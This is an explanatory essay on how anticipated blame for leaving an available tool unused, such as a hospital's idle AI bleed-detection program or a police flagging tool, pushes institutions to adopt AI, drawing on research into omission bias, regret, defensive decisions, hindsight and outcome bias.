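# How fear of blame for not using an available capability pushes institutions to deploy AI

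## What the pressure is and the terms needed to describe it

People blame institutions for harm they cause, and also for harm they could have prevented. A hospital, police force or intelligence agency that has a useful tool but doesn't use it risks the second kind of blame. If something goes wrong that the tool might have stopped, somebody will ask why nobody used it. The people who run these institutions know this, and some of them adopt a tool, or keep one they would rather drop, mainly to avoid that question. Using the tool may be the safer choice for the person who approves it even if it does more harm than good.

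### A scan-reading program that stays off

In an invented case, a hospital buys a program that reads CT scans of the head and flags those that may show bleeding inside the skull. After a three-month trial, the head of radiology switches it off. Most of its flags were wrong, and checking them delayed her staff in reading other patients' scans. She thought patients were slightly worse off with the program. Eight months later, a radiologist on a night shift overlooks a small bleed and the patient dies. A journalist then finds out that the hospital still has a licence for the program.

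Her reason for switching it off is realistic. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had such a program, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, in their daily work. Only 12 thought its false alerts were acceptably rare, and 22 said the time spent checking them outweighed the benefits. Yet 23 believed it made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift, and 19 would have recommended keeping it. These are opinions from one network, unsupported by data on patient outcomes, but they show that competent people could decide either way.

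*Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024), an earlier paper by the lead author and other colleagues, measured performance in the same network. The program flagged 1,192 scans on which the radiologist also reported a bleed and missed another 384. It also flagged 4,464 scans on which the radiologist found nothing, so about four flags in five were wrong. Radiologists spent roughly a minute longer on a wrongly flagged scan than on an unflagged scan with no reported bleed. The study treated the radiologist's report as the truth, so its counts cannot show how many bleeds the program would catch that a radiologist misses, and the invented case depends on that number.

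Several terms are needed to describe the case. An *omission* is not doing something one could have done. A *commission* is doing something, as opposed to letting it happen. Towards the patient who died, the hospital's failure was an omission: it did not run the program on his scan. (Switching the program off eight months earlier was an act, and a hostile lawyer would describe it as one.)

The program is an *unused capability*, meaning a tool, power or piece of information that an institution had, or could readily have had, and did not use. The term also covers a hospital that could readily have bought the program but didn't, and it covers more hospitals as such programs get cheaper. A capability can go unused because the organisation doesn't acquire it or because the person meant to use it doesn't. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Chen, 2025) separates these two choices and gives the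 example of a doctor who may not use a model that no colleague has endorsed.

*Blame for non-use* is blame for a harm that an unused capability might have prevented. *Blame for use* is blame for a harm that using the capability caused. The head of radiology would face blame for use if she had left the program on and a wrong flag had led a doctor to withhold a clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient who needed it.

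A *miss* is a real illness or threat that nobody acted on, and a *false alarm* is action against one that was not there. Here, both terms describe what the institution does, which can differ from what its software does. Radiologists found the 384 bleeds that the program failed to flag, so these were not misses by the network. The program's 4,464 wrong flags became false alarms only when somebody acted on them, even if they only called a colleague for a second look.

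### What reviewers see and what nobody reviews

A *reviewer* is anyone who judges the decision afterwards, such as a juror, an inquiry, a legislature, the press, or voters. Reviewers usually start from a harm and work back to the decision, so what they see depends on how things turned out.

| | A patient comes to harm | No patient comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Program off** | A radiologist overlooks a bleed. The death starts a review, and the idle program comes to light. Likely result: blame for non-use. | Radiologists find the bleeds themselves and lose no time on wrong flags. Nobody reviews this. |
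| **Program on** | A wrong flag leads to the wrong treatment, and a review finds it. Likely result: blame for use. Or a scan waits too long while staff check flags, which is hard to trace. | The program helps to catch a bleed, or its wrong flags cost a few minutes each. A log may record the catches. Nobody reviews the minutes. |

Almost all reviews concern the left-hand column, although almost all patients belong in the right-hand one. If the head of radiology was right to switch the program off, the benefit was that patients had their scans read a little sooner, without knowing they had been spared a delay. It took a study of 61,704 scans to find the extra minute per wrong flag.

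The left-hand column is also uneven, because harm from using the program is harder to trace than harm from not using it. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026), a paper on how hospitals should test such software on their own patients, warns that a very sensitive program can do harm if it produces too many alerts or draws attention away from the scans it did not flag. The file of a patient harmed in that way looks ordinary, showing a scan, a delay and a bad result but nothing that points to the program. People can more easily explain the death in the top-left cell, by saying that the hospital had the tool and did not use it.

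That story is also weaker than it sounds. In the 2024 figures, the program failed to flag about one bleed in four. Several radiologists in the later survey said it mostly caught obvious bleeds, and a bleed that a trained reader has overlooked is less likely to be obvious. The program might have caught it, and a fair review would estimate how likely that was. It would also examine the other three cells of the table, because the top-left cell alone cannot show whether leaving the program off was a mistake.

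### From one death to the next decision

The pressure builds in steps. A capability is available but unused, and a harm occurs. Reviewers look back and blame somebody for not using it. Later decision-makers expect the same treatment and change their choices. Any of these steps can fail, and the middle ones depend on how people assign blame.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) lists beliefs, emotions and sanctions among the responses that count as blame in the ordinary sense. For the head of an institution, the sanctions matter most. *A Theory of Blame*, by the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), distinguishes blame from anger and judgements of wrongness, which often accompany it. Anger can be about the weather or a sore tooth and needs no justification. A judgement of wrongness is about an act, while blame is about a person or group, and whoever expresses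 blame must be able to justify it.

In their model, people who notice a bad event first ask whether someone caused it, then whether that person meant to. If the person did, they consider the reasons, and good reasons reduce the blame. If not, they ask whether the person *should* have prevented the event (obligation) and *could* have (capacity). Nobody at the hospital intended the death, so most reviewers would ask about obligation and capacity. The obligation is clear, since hospitals exist to find such things. The remaining question is capacity, which in this model includes the tools the person had available.

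An unused program therefore makes the hospital easier to blame, even though it changes nothing for the patient. If the hospital had never owned one, a reviewer would have to argue that it should have bought one. Since it did, the reviewer only has to argue that it should have used it. Malle and colleagues add that capacity can strengthen obligation, as when knowledge of a risk creates a duty to take special care. They cite an experiment in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when a neglected precaution, putting on seat belts, was prominent. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to their article, argues that judgements of blame and thoughts about what could have happened instead may influence each other repeatedly. If that is right, a reviewer already inclined to blame the hospital may look for something it could have done, and an unused licensed program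 is easy to find.

Blame for non-use is still not certain. The head of radiology has a reason, and a reviewer who took the time to understand it might accept it. Blame also depends on whether people judge omissions more leniently than acts, as many experiments suggest, and on how much knowing about the death makes the danger look obvious in retrospect.

The last two steps concern other people. After reading the newspaper, the head of radiology in the next town leaves her own program on, though she had also meant to switch it off. She is responding to *anticipated blame*, the blame a decision-maker expects, at the time of choosing, to receive if things go badly. None of her patients has died, and her only new evidence about the program is one case.

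### Regret, liability and honest concern

She might have left it on for other reasons, and from outside they all look alike.

One term is *anticipated regret*. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, define regret as an emotion of self-blame that people feel when they realise or imagine that they would be better off had they decided differently. A doctor can therefore regret a decision that nobody else knows about. Zeelenberg and Pieters argue that people anticipate regret when a decision is difficult and important and they expect to learn soon how both the chosen and the rejected option turned out. If a hospital leaves a scan-reading program off and a patient dies, anyone can run the program on the stored images the next morning to see what it would have found. If the hospital leaves the program on, nobody can replay the week without it to see whose scan would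 have come up sooner.

Regret can also push the other way, depending on what is customary. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked people to imagine being a new analyst who consults either an AI tool or a senior colleague and whose client then complains about the report. Participants reported more regret when they chose differently from others in the firm. They also reported more regret after choosing the AI tool, though less so where using it was the norm. On that evidence, a radiologist would expect to regret relying on the program in a department where everybody ignores it, and the balance would shift towards regretting ignoring it in a department where everybody runs it. The experiment measured regret over a poor consulting report, which is much less serious than a death.

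Regret and concern for reputation also affect each other. In *The role of anticipated regret in choosing for others* (Kumano, Hamilton and Bahrami, 2021), 50 people chose between pairs of gambles, sometimes for their own money and sometimes for a friend's, with the friend either watching or out of the room. After each choice, the player saw what both gambles had paid. Players chose more cautiously when watched, avoiding both risk and possible regret. Regret influenced them less when the friend's money was at stake than when their own was. This suggests that being watched and being responsible for somebody else are separate influences, and that they had opposite effects on regret here. The bonuses were only a pound or two, so the study is weak evidence of how much either effect matters in a hospital.

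*Legal liability* is the risk that a court will hold the institution or its staff answerable. It overlaps with blame, but either can occur without the other: a hospital can win the lawsuit and still dismiss its head of radiology, or settle quietly and never appear in the press. Liability can also discourage using the tool, because a program that is off leaves no recommendation on file that a radiologist could have ignored. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 21 of the 65 radiologists felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the program, and one wrote that it "could potentially 'frame' me".

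The remaining motive is *honest concern* for the people who might be harmed. The death in the neighbouring town may simply have made the head of radiology reconsider what her own staff miss on night shifts. One case is weak evidence, but changing her mind because of it would not be cowardly.

Imagining changes to the situation helps to tell these motives apart. If no outsider could ever learn that the hospital had the program, anticipated blame would disappear, along with most of the legal risk, but regret and concern would remain. If the law gave the hospital full immunity, only the legal risk would disappear, because newspapers could still blame the hospital. If the head of radiology retired and never heard how any patient fared, she would have little regret to fear, but she could still care what happened to them. Real decisions rarely offer such clean comparisons, so evidence that institutions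 use a tool more after a scandal does not by itself show that fear of blame was the cause.

### When a choice counts as distorted

Fear of blame sometimes improves decisions. Malle and colleagues treat blame as a way for communities to regulate behaviour. If the head of radiology believed the program helped patients but had left it off because installing updates was a nuisance, the prospect of an inquiry would push her towards doing what she already thought was right.

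The pressure distorts a decision when the decision-maker chooses something other than what they think is best for the people they serve. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, call this a *defensive decision*: a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but deliberately chooses another for self-protection. Their opening example is a manager who has already decided what to do but hires consultants to have someone to blame if it fails. The head of radiology in the next town makes a defensive decision if she still thinks her patients would be better off with the program switched off.

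Artinger and colleagues asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5, and 80% admitted to at least one. The question began with a statement that such decisions are frequent, which may have made them easier to admit or imagine. The researchers think the figure is too low because people under-report such decisions. The figure does not measure blame for not using an available capability. Of the examples managers supplied, 35% were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates and 19% were about giving in to superiors. Most managers, unlike most physicians, did not see legal consequences as an important cause.

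In the survey, managers whose teams responded to failure by looking for its causes rather than someone to blame reported fewer defensive decisions, although a correlation cannot show which came first. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence of cause. In this later experiment with 315 managers, they decided more defensively when a scenario combined a team in which it was unsafe to admit mistakes with a leader who lacked authenticity.

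A defensive decision can be a risky one. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis who bought an asset they thought overpriced because everyone else was buying it. A defensive decision can also mean doing less. *Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, describes officials who do nothing, or choose something less useful to the public, because they fear personal loss. The same head of radiology might switch off a program she believed in if she worked in a hospital where a wrong flag had just led to a ruined treatment and a lawsuit.

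This test uses the decision-maker's own view of what is best, which may be mistaken. A doctor who sincerely overrates a program and switches it on has made an error rather than a defensive decision. A harder problem is that fear can change the belief itself. Someone who dreads the inquiry may sincerely come to think that the program is better than the trial showed, and she would not report her decision in a survey about choices made against one's better judgement.

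## When failing to act is blamed more than acting

Most research finds that people generally condemn a harmful act more than an equally harmful failure to act, which suggests that the head of radiology was safe from blame when she switched the program off. If reviewers always judged this way, an institution could protect itself by leaving its tools unused, and fear of blame would never lead it to adopt one. Blame for non-use can drive decisions only where something shrinks or reverses this difference.

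### The usual preference for harm by omission

The best-known demonstration comes from Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. They paid 57 students to read stories about people who want a harm to happen. In one, John is due to play Ivan, a far better player, in a tennis final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which Ivan is allergic. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing. Ivan gets a stomach ache either way, and John wins. Thirty-seven students rated the silence less immoral than the recommendation, and one rated it more immoral. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and an innocent driver is fined. Thirty-nine students judged the witness's silence more leniently than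 the lie, and none judged it more harshly.

Spranca and colleagues use the term *omission bias* for judging a harmful act worse than an omission with the same intention, knowledge and result. They accept that distinguishing acts from omissions is usually reasonable, because omissions often come from ignorance and acts usually take more effort and intent, but they think people go wrong when they apply the distinction where those differences are missing. Some philosophers disagree and think the distinction matters in itself. An institution doesn't need to settle that argument to predict how its reviewers will react.

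Of the 26 students who judged John's silence more leniently and explained themselves clearly, 22 said the difference was justified because he did more to cause the stomach ache by speaking than by staying silent. By the same reasoning, a bleed caused the patient's death in the invented case, and the unused program was only a background condition.

These students read all the endings side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the contrast, whereas a newspaper reader sees only one ending. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020), each of 313 American adults therefore read one randomly chosen ending to each story. They still rated acts as more immoral than failures to act (d = 0.45 to 0.47) and assigned more responsibility for them (d = 0.40 to 0.53). Here d is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, so the gaps were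 about half the typical spread of the ratings.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 49 such effects from 21 samples. The average effect was g = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), where g is d with a small correction for sample size. The effect was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, but the effect remained after most corrections.

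An average of 0.45 allows for many exceptions. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging the act will be harsher than a randomly chosen person judging the omission about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. At the bottom of the interval, the difference would be too small for most institutions to rely on.

People also blame omissions, though less than comparable acts. Spranca and colleagues asked another 48 people to imagine being a doctor whose patient has an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A procedure would remove that danger but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants gave treating an average of 53 and doing nothing −38. When the two percentages were swapped, treating fell to −52 and doing nothing rose to 63. Participants rated the riskier option lower when it was treatment (−52) than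 when it was inaction (−38), as omission bias predicts, but they disapproved of both.

A minority preferred not to treat even when treatment was safer, making that choice in 13% of such comparisons. One justification was that, with treatment, "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

### Omission as a way to avoid punishment

That participant was thinking about blame before anything had gone wrong. In *The Omission Strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) tested whether people choose omissions to avoid blame when real money is involved. One player, the owner, started with a dollar. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 cents or 90 cents of it. If the taker let the clock run out, a computer gave the taker 85 cents and left the owner with nothing. Doing nothing was worse for both players than taking 90 cents.

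The share of takers who let the clock run out was 28% when nobody could punish them and 51% when a bystander could fine them up to 30 cents. In a second experiment, which added the option of an even split, the share rose from 21% to 49% when punishment was possible.

In the first experiment, bystanders fined takers an average of 20.8 cents for taking 90 cents and 14.4 cents for letting the clock run out. After the fine, a taker who waited would keep 70.6 cents on average, compared with 69.2 cents for one who took the 90 cents. Waiting therefore gained the taker 1.4 cents and cost the owner 10. In another version, takers could reach the same 85-cent result only by actively choosing it. Bystanders fined that choice more than taking 90 cents, and few takers made it. Waiting passively had lowered the takers' fines, even though it left both taker and owner with less money before fines.

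DeScioli and colleagues conclude that people choose omissions as a strategy, not by mistake. If they are right, the habit should be easy to reverse, because people who do nothing to get a smaller fine should act once acting brings the smaller fine.

The owners, who lost the money, saw less difference than bystanders did between taking it openly and letting the clock run out. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, bystanders rated taking it openly 5.5 and letting the clock run out 4.3. Owners rated them 4.6 and 4.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A dead patient's family might likewise see little difference between a hospital that did harm and one that let it happen, and families are often the ones who complain.

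Even bystanders punish omissions when they can see who was responsible. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021), 580 people played a repeated game for money in groups of five. In one version, a player could press a red button to gain 40 units while a victim lost 120. Two other players could each press a green button to undo the loss, which cost 40 units, split between them if both pressed. When somebody pressed red and nobody pressed green, a bystander could propose fines for all three, which the victim could accept or reject. Players tended to punish the act more, but they also imposed substantial fines for omissions. Many thought it equally fair to punish both, and those players were the most likely to do so.

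The researchers suggest that people focus on punishing acts rather than omissions partly because it takes less effort. If one person drops litter on a beach, everybody who walks past could have picked it up, so punishing the litterer means punishing one person instead of many. To test this, they ran another version in which the harm required two acts but only one omission. Players shifted somewhat towards punishing the one person who failed to act, but on average they still preferred to punish acts. A hospital that doesn't use its scan-reading program is more like that person than the crowd on the beach, because hardly anyone else could have run the program on the patient's scan.

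### Roles that carry a duty to protect

Hospitals, police forces and intelligence agencies also differ from passers-by because protecting people is their job. In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) ran three experiments with stories about friends, strangers, or a person with authority over another. Participants judged harmful acts worse than harmful omissions overall, but the difference was smaller for people in roles with more responsibility. Haidt and Baron think participants judged those people more by outcomes and less by whether they had broken a prohibition.

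This evidence supports a smaller difference, with no reversal. Yeung and colleagues also found signs that responsibility attached to a role changes the size of omission bias, but they had too few studies to be confident. Duty alone probably removes some of the protection that institutions would get from doing nothing. (Some duties to use a device are legal ones, which adds a separate pressure in medicine.)

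People also tend to hold whoever is in charge responsible. *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility* (Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar, 2018) reports an experiment with 209 people about a manager and a technician who discuss a cheap spare part that will increase pollution. Neither cares about the environment, and the company installs the part. Participants blamed the manager more than the technician, even when the technician made the decision. Letting the technician decide did not reduce the manager's blame, although participants then saw the two as about equally responsible for causing the harm.

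The story is about an act, so it cannot show how people compare acts with omissions. But it does suggest that the head of radiology would avoid little blame by letting a junior colleague decide whether to run the program, because people would still expect her, as the person in charge, to handle such decisions.

### After an earlier failure

The clearest reversal comes from the first experiment in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002), in which 165 students read about two football coaches. One brings in three new players for the next match, the other keeps his team as it is, and both teams lose 3–0. When the story gave no earlier result, 41 of 55 students thought the coach who changed his team would feel more regret. When both teams had won their previous match, 50 of 55 thought so. When both had lost their previous match 4–0, 37 of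 55 thought the coach who changed nothing would feel more regret.

Reviewers judge responsibility, which is different from regret. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore also asked 75 students to rate how responsible each coach was for the defeat, from 1 (very little) to 7 (very much).

| Result of the previous match | Coach who changed the team | Coach who kept the same team |
|---|---|---|
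| Won | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Not mentioned | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lost | 3.2 | 5.2 |

The two coaches' decisions and the final score are the same in every row, so the previous result alone shifted responsibility from the coach who acted to the one who did not. Zeelenberg and colleagues explain that a bad previous result gives people a reason to act. Keeping the same team then becomes the choice that needs explaining, while a coach who changes the team and loses can at least say that he tried.

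The earlier failure has to suggest that something needs to change. In a third experiment, with 100 students, both coaches ran amateur teams. When the previous defeat was against another amateur team, 42 of 50 students held the passive coach more responsible for the next defeat. When it was against a top professional team, only 28 of 50 did, close to an even split. Amateurs expect to lose to professionals, so that defeat gives their coach little reason to change anything.

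The hospital's first death may have the same effect as the first defeat. If another patient dies of an overlooked bleed while the program is still off, reviewers will ask why the hospital changed nothing and will find the original trial less convincing. The third experiment implies that they should ask this only if the first death was informative about the program. A death from a bleed too faint for the program to detect resembles a defeat by professionals, because it gives no reason to switch the program on. The students knew who the opponents were, but a newspaper reader may not know whether the program could have detected the bleed.

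Feldman (2019), in *What is normal?*, repeated the coaching scenario with 231 students in Hong Kong and found a weaker effect. He also described the coaches' society as valuing either activity or keeping things as they are. Participants rated which coach would feel more regret. An earlier defeat shifted their answers towards the passive coach (d = 0.51), and a society that values activity shifted them more (d = 0.81). When both conditions applied, participants clearly expected the passive coach to feel more regret. An earlier failure may therefore need to be combined with social norms that favour action before inaction becomes the more regretted choice.

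Goalkeepers are expected to act when facing a penalty, and Bar-Eli and colleagues (2007), whose study Feldman cites, found that this expectation led to stronger regret over inaction. A keeper who stands still and concedes a goal looks as if he did not try, while one who dives the wrong way has done what everyone expects. If most radiology departments ran a scan-reading program, a department that left its own switched off would be in a similar position to the keeper who stands still.

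*Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, a review by Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), uses normality to explain both the usual finding and its reversal. People react more strongly to a bad outcome when it follows a departure from what they consider normal, because they can easily imagine the normal choice instead. They therefore react more strongly to a harmful omission when they expect action, and to a harmful act when doing nothing is normal. The review also suggests that the prospect of causing harm can make inaction the normal choice again, which would help explain cases where people blame using a capability more than not using it.

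What people count as acting depends partly on how the options are described. In *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, Feldman and Wong (2018) asked people to imagine running a project to build a device that hides aircraft from radar, with half the budget spent and a better product just launched by a competitor. In the first of four experiments, people who read that the project would continue only if they took action to approve more money rated their willingness to continue at 57 out of 100 on average. The average was 40 among those who read that it would continue unless they took action to stop it. The combined effect across the four experiments was d = 0.37.

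Bad news seems to make people want to act, even if that means spending more on a failing project. After a death, switching on a program the hospital already owns is an obvious way to act. Keeping it off and leaving the night staff undisturbed might protect patients better, but the head of radiology would struggle to present that as a response to the death.

Much of this evidence concerns regret, which can be a poor guide to blame. In the replication by Jamison and colleagues, participants blamed acts more but expected slightly more regret after omissions (d = 0.19 to 0.26). Feldman recounts an older experiment by Kahneman and Miller about two drivers who are each robbed by a hitchhiker they pick up. The first driver almost never gives lifts, and the second often does. Of 138 participants, 88% expected the first driver to feel more regret, but 77% expected other people to criticise the second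 more. The responsibility ratings in the coaching experiments are therefore better evidence about reviewers than the regret ratings, although they come from students judging football matches.

### What owning the tool adds

An institution's equipment can change how much blame it gets even if its duties and history stay the same. Suppose a patient dies at each of two hospitals because a radiologist missed the same kind of bleed. Only one hospital has a licence for a scan-reading program, and it leaves the program off. Under the model by Malle and colleagues, that hospital should get more blame, because the two have the same obligation and differ only in capacity.

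Capacity increases blame here because the hospital already has an obligation to its patients. An engineer at the software company might also have been able to run the program on the scan, but few people would blame her, since checking that hospital's patients was not her job. Institutions that exist to protect people already have such an obligation, and buying a tool adds to their capacity.

Owning a program also makes it harder to excuse not using it. Spranca and colleagues found that people judge omissions more leniently partly because the harm would have happened anyway if the person had been absent or had not known that acting would help. A hospital that bought the program and tested it for three months can hardly say it didn't know what the program was for. The trial also gives the head of radiology her best defence, because it showed her that most flags were wrong. But if reviewers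 skip the results and notice only that she had the program and turned it off, the trial will count against her. A manager who expects this has a reason not to run a trial at all.

The prediction that buying a tool increases blame is an inference from the model. The experiments on salad dressing, coaches and coloured buttons do not test it, because the people accused of an omission had the means to act in every case. The seat-belt experiment that Malle and colleagues cite comes closer, but it varied how prominent a neglected precaution was, not whether the driver had it.

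A direct test would describe the same death to every participant and vary only whether the hospital owned the program. It would also need a version in which the hospital had tried the program and dropped it for good reasons. Some participants might think better of that hospital than of one that had never looked into such programs. In that case, buying the program could reduce blame.

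## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement of a tool left unused

Everyone who reviews the invented case knows that a patient died, which the head of radiology did not know when she switched the program off. That knowledge can mislead a reviewer in three ways. *Hindsight bias* makes the death seem easier to predict than it was. *Outcome bias* leads the reviewer to judge her decision by how it turned out rather than by what she knew at the time. The reviewer may also overrate the chance that the program would have saved the patient.

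These errors can occur separately. A reviewer who accepts that an overlooked bleed was unlikely may still condemn her because someone died. Another may judge the odds and the decision fairly but assume, without checking, that the program would have caught this bleed.

### Making the harm look predictable

The standard experiments on hindsight bias appear in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of real but unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. Some students estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Others first read a sentence stating which outcome had occurred, and for most of them that sentence was false.

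Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Reporting an outcome raised the probability assigned to it in all 24 comparisons that Fischhoff made. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

Trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. He asked another 94 to guess what uninformed students had answered, which is close to what a reviewer has to do. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

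Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account of the war mentioned that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Someone reading the hospital's trial report after a death may likewise dwell on the bleeds that the program caught and pass over its false alarms.

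*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested a case much closer to a tool left unused. A city employs drawbridge operators in the months when boats use the river, and must decide whether to pay for one in winter too, to raise the bridge if ice and debris threaten to dam the river. An operator would cost $100,000 a winter, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. American courts often use a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost is less than the probability of the harm times the loss (B < P × L). With these figures, the city should hire an operator only if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%.

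Kamin and Rachlinski played 76 Stanford students half an hour of recorded testimony about a city that could hire an operator to guard against floods. Twenty-five students heard it as a planning hearing held before any flood, and 6 of them chose to hire the operator. The other 51 heard almost the same evidence as a trial held after a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only what the city knew at the time, but 29 held the city liable for not hiring an operator.

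The rise from 24% to 57% may not be entirely hindsight bias. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame, and some participants may have decided that the city was liable and then written down a probability above 10% to match. Kamin and Rachlinski also concede that people might underestimate the risk of floods that have not happened yet, in which case the planners' view would be the distorted one. Whatever the cause, a city that went without the precaution, as most participants chose to do beforehand, would probably be found liable by most of those judging it after a flood.

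### Condemning a decision because it ended badly

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told participants how likely each outcome was, so that learning the result gave them no further information about the quality of the decision. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One was a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated it 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, though those seven had also given better ratings to decisions that ended well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people, giving the good and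 bad outcomes to different people, and again found the bias.

Their second experiment included a test that was not worth doing. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her doctor agree to treat it at once only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of such cancers but would also give a positive result for 20% of healthy women. Of 100 women like her, 4 with cancer and 19 without would test positive, so a positive result would raise her chance only to 4 in 23, or 17%. The doctor should skip the X-ray because it has costs and risks, and neither result would lead to immediate treatment.

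Students rated the doctor's thinking on a scale from −30 to 30. Baron and Hershey later repeated the same cases, stating more firmly that the doctor had no further information and leaving out the ratings of participants who thought outcomes should count.

| Doctor's decision | What the woman turned out to have | Rating by 41 students | Rating in the later version, with 29 students |
|---|---|---|---|
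| Ran the X-ray, which was negative | Cancer | 11.2 | 13.4 |
| Ran the X-ray, which was negative | No cancer | 16.8 | 18.7 |
| Skipped the X-ray | Cancer | −9.3 | −11.0 |
| Skipped the X-ray | No cancer | −1.0 | −10.5 |

In the first version, a doctor who skipped the X-ray scored about eight points worse if the woman had cancer. That gap nearly disappeared in the later version, so the evidence for outcome bias about an unused test is mixed. The preference for running the test was much more consistent. Students approved of a doctor who ran a pointless X-ray that missed a cancer, and disapproved of one who skipped it when the woman was healthy. The students may not have done the arithmetic, but newspaper readers and jurors are unlikely to do it either.

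Professional reviewers respond to outcomes too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anaesthetists 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and each reviewer saw one version of each case. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28. The effect appeared in 15 of 21 cases. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, these doctors had no stated probabilities. Some may have thought that a permanent injury was more foreseeable, or that it pointed to a mistake missing from the case notes.

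### One true flag and ten thousand false ones

Suppose a police force serves a million people, ten of whom will carry out an attack. It has a tool that flags 90% of future attackers and 1% of everyone else. The tool flags nine future attackers and about 10,000 other people, so only about 1 in 1,100 of the people flagged is a future attacker.

A flagged person is more likely to be an attacker than a person picked at random, whose chance is only 1 in 100,000. But if each follow-up takes an officer two days, following up every flag would occupy about 90 officers for a year. The force decides against it, and one of the nine flagged attackers kills several people.

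A reviewer who searches the records for the attacker's name finds one flag, and it was correct. Nobody looks up the 10,000 flagged people who did nothing. Hindsight bias would make the attacker look like an obvious danger, although before the attack nothing set his flag apart from the other 10,008. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote in her study of Pearl Harbor that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear". A reviewer free of hindsight bias might accept the figure of 1 in 1,100 and still condemn the force because people died.

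The reviewer may also assume that a follow-up would have stopped him. Suppose officers who interviewed a real attacker would recognise the danger half the time, and could then prevent the attack half the time. The chance of stopping this man would have been one in four. Following up all 10,009 flags would prevent two or three attacks and would take about 40 officer-years per attack prevented. Whether that is a good use of officers depends on what else they would have been doing and on how the visits would affect 10,000 innocent people, and the reviewer cannot learn either from one man's file.

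The experiments described above do not measure this last error. Kamin and Rachlinski told participants that an operator would have prevented the flood, which few real defendants would concede.

The reviewer has good evidence that the tool can detect attackers, because it flagged this one. If it flagged 1% of people at random, it would have had a 1% chance of flagging him, compared with 90% if it works as described. But the reviewer can't tell from his flag how many innocent people the tool flags, because his file would look the same whether that rate were 1% or 20%.

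### Why records count against their owner

The stored flag, which one search can find, shows that the police had a warning about the attacker and gives its date. In the model of blame by Malle and colleagues, that is evidence that the police had the capacity to prevent the attack.

The flood experiment included such a record, a memorandum in which the city's disaster commission listed several hazards of the new bridge, including car accidents, boat collisions and flooding, and recommended considering a winter operator. Before the flood, 19 of 25 participants read it and still thought an operator was not worth the money. After a flood, the same memorandum can easily look like a warning that the city ignored. Because every participant saw it, the experiment cannot show how much blame the memorandum added.

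Stored data also let a reviewer find out what the rejected option would have produced. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man takes a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On the scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have won. Baron and Hershey used gambles because in medicine the result of the option not taken is usually unknown. But a hospital can learn that result by running its idle program on the stored scan. The head of radiology then looks worse if the program flags the bleed that killed the patient, and better if it doesn't.

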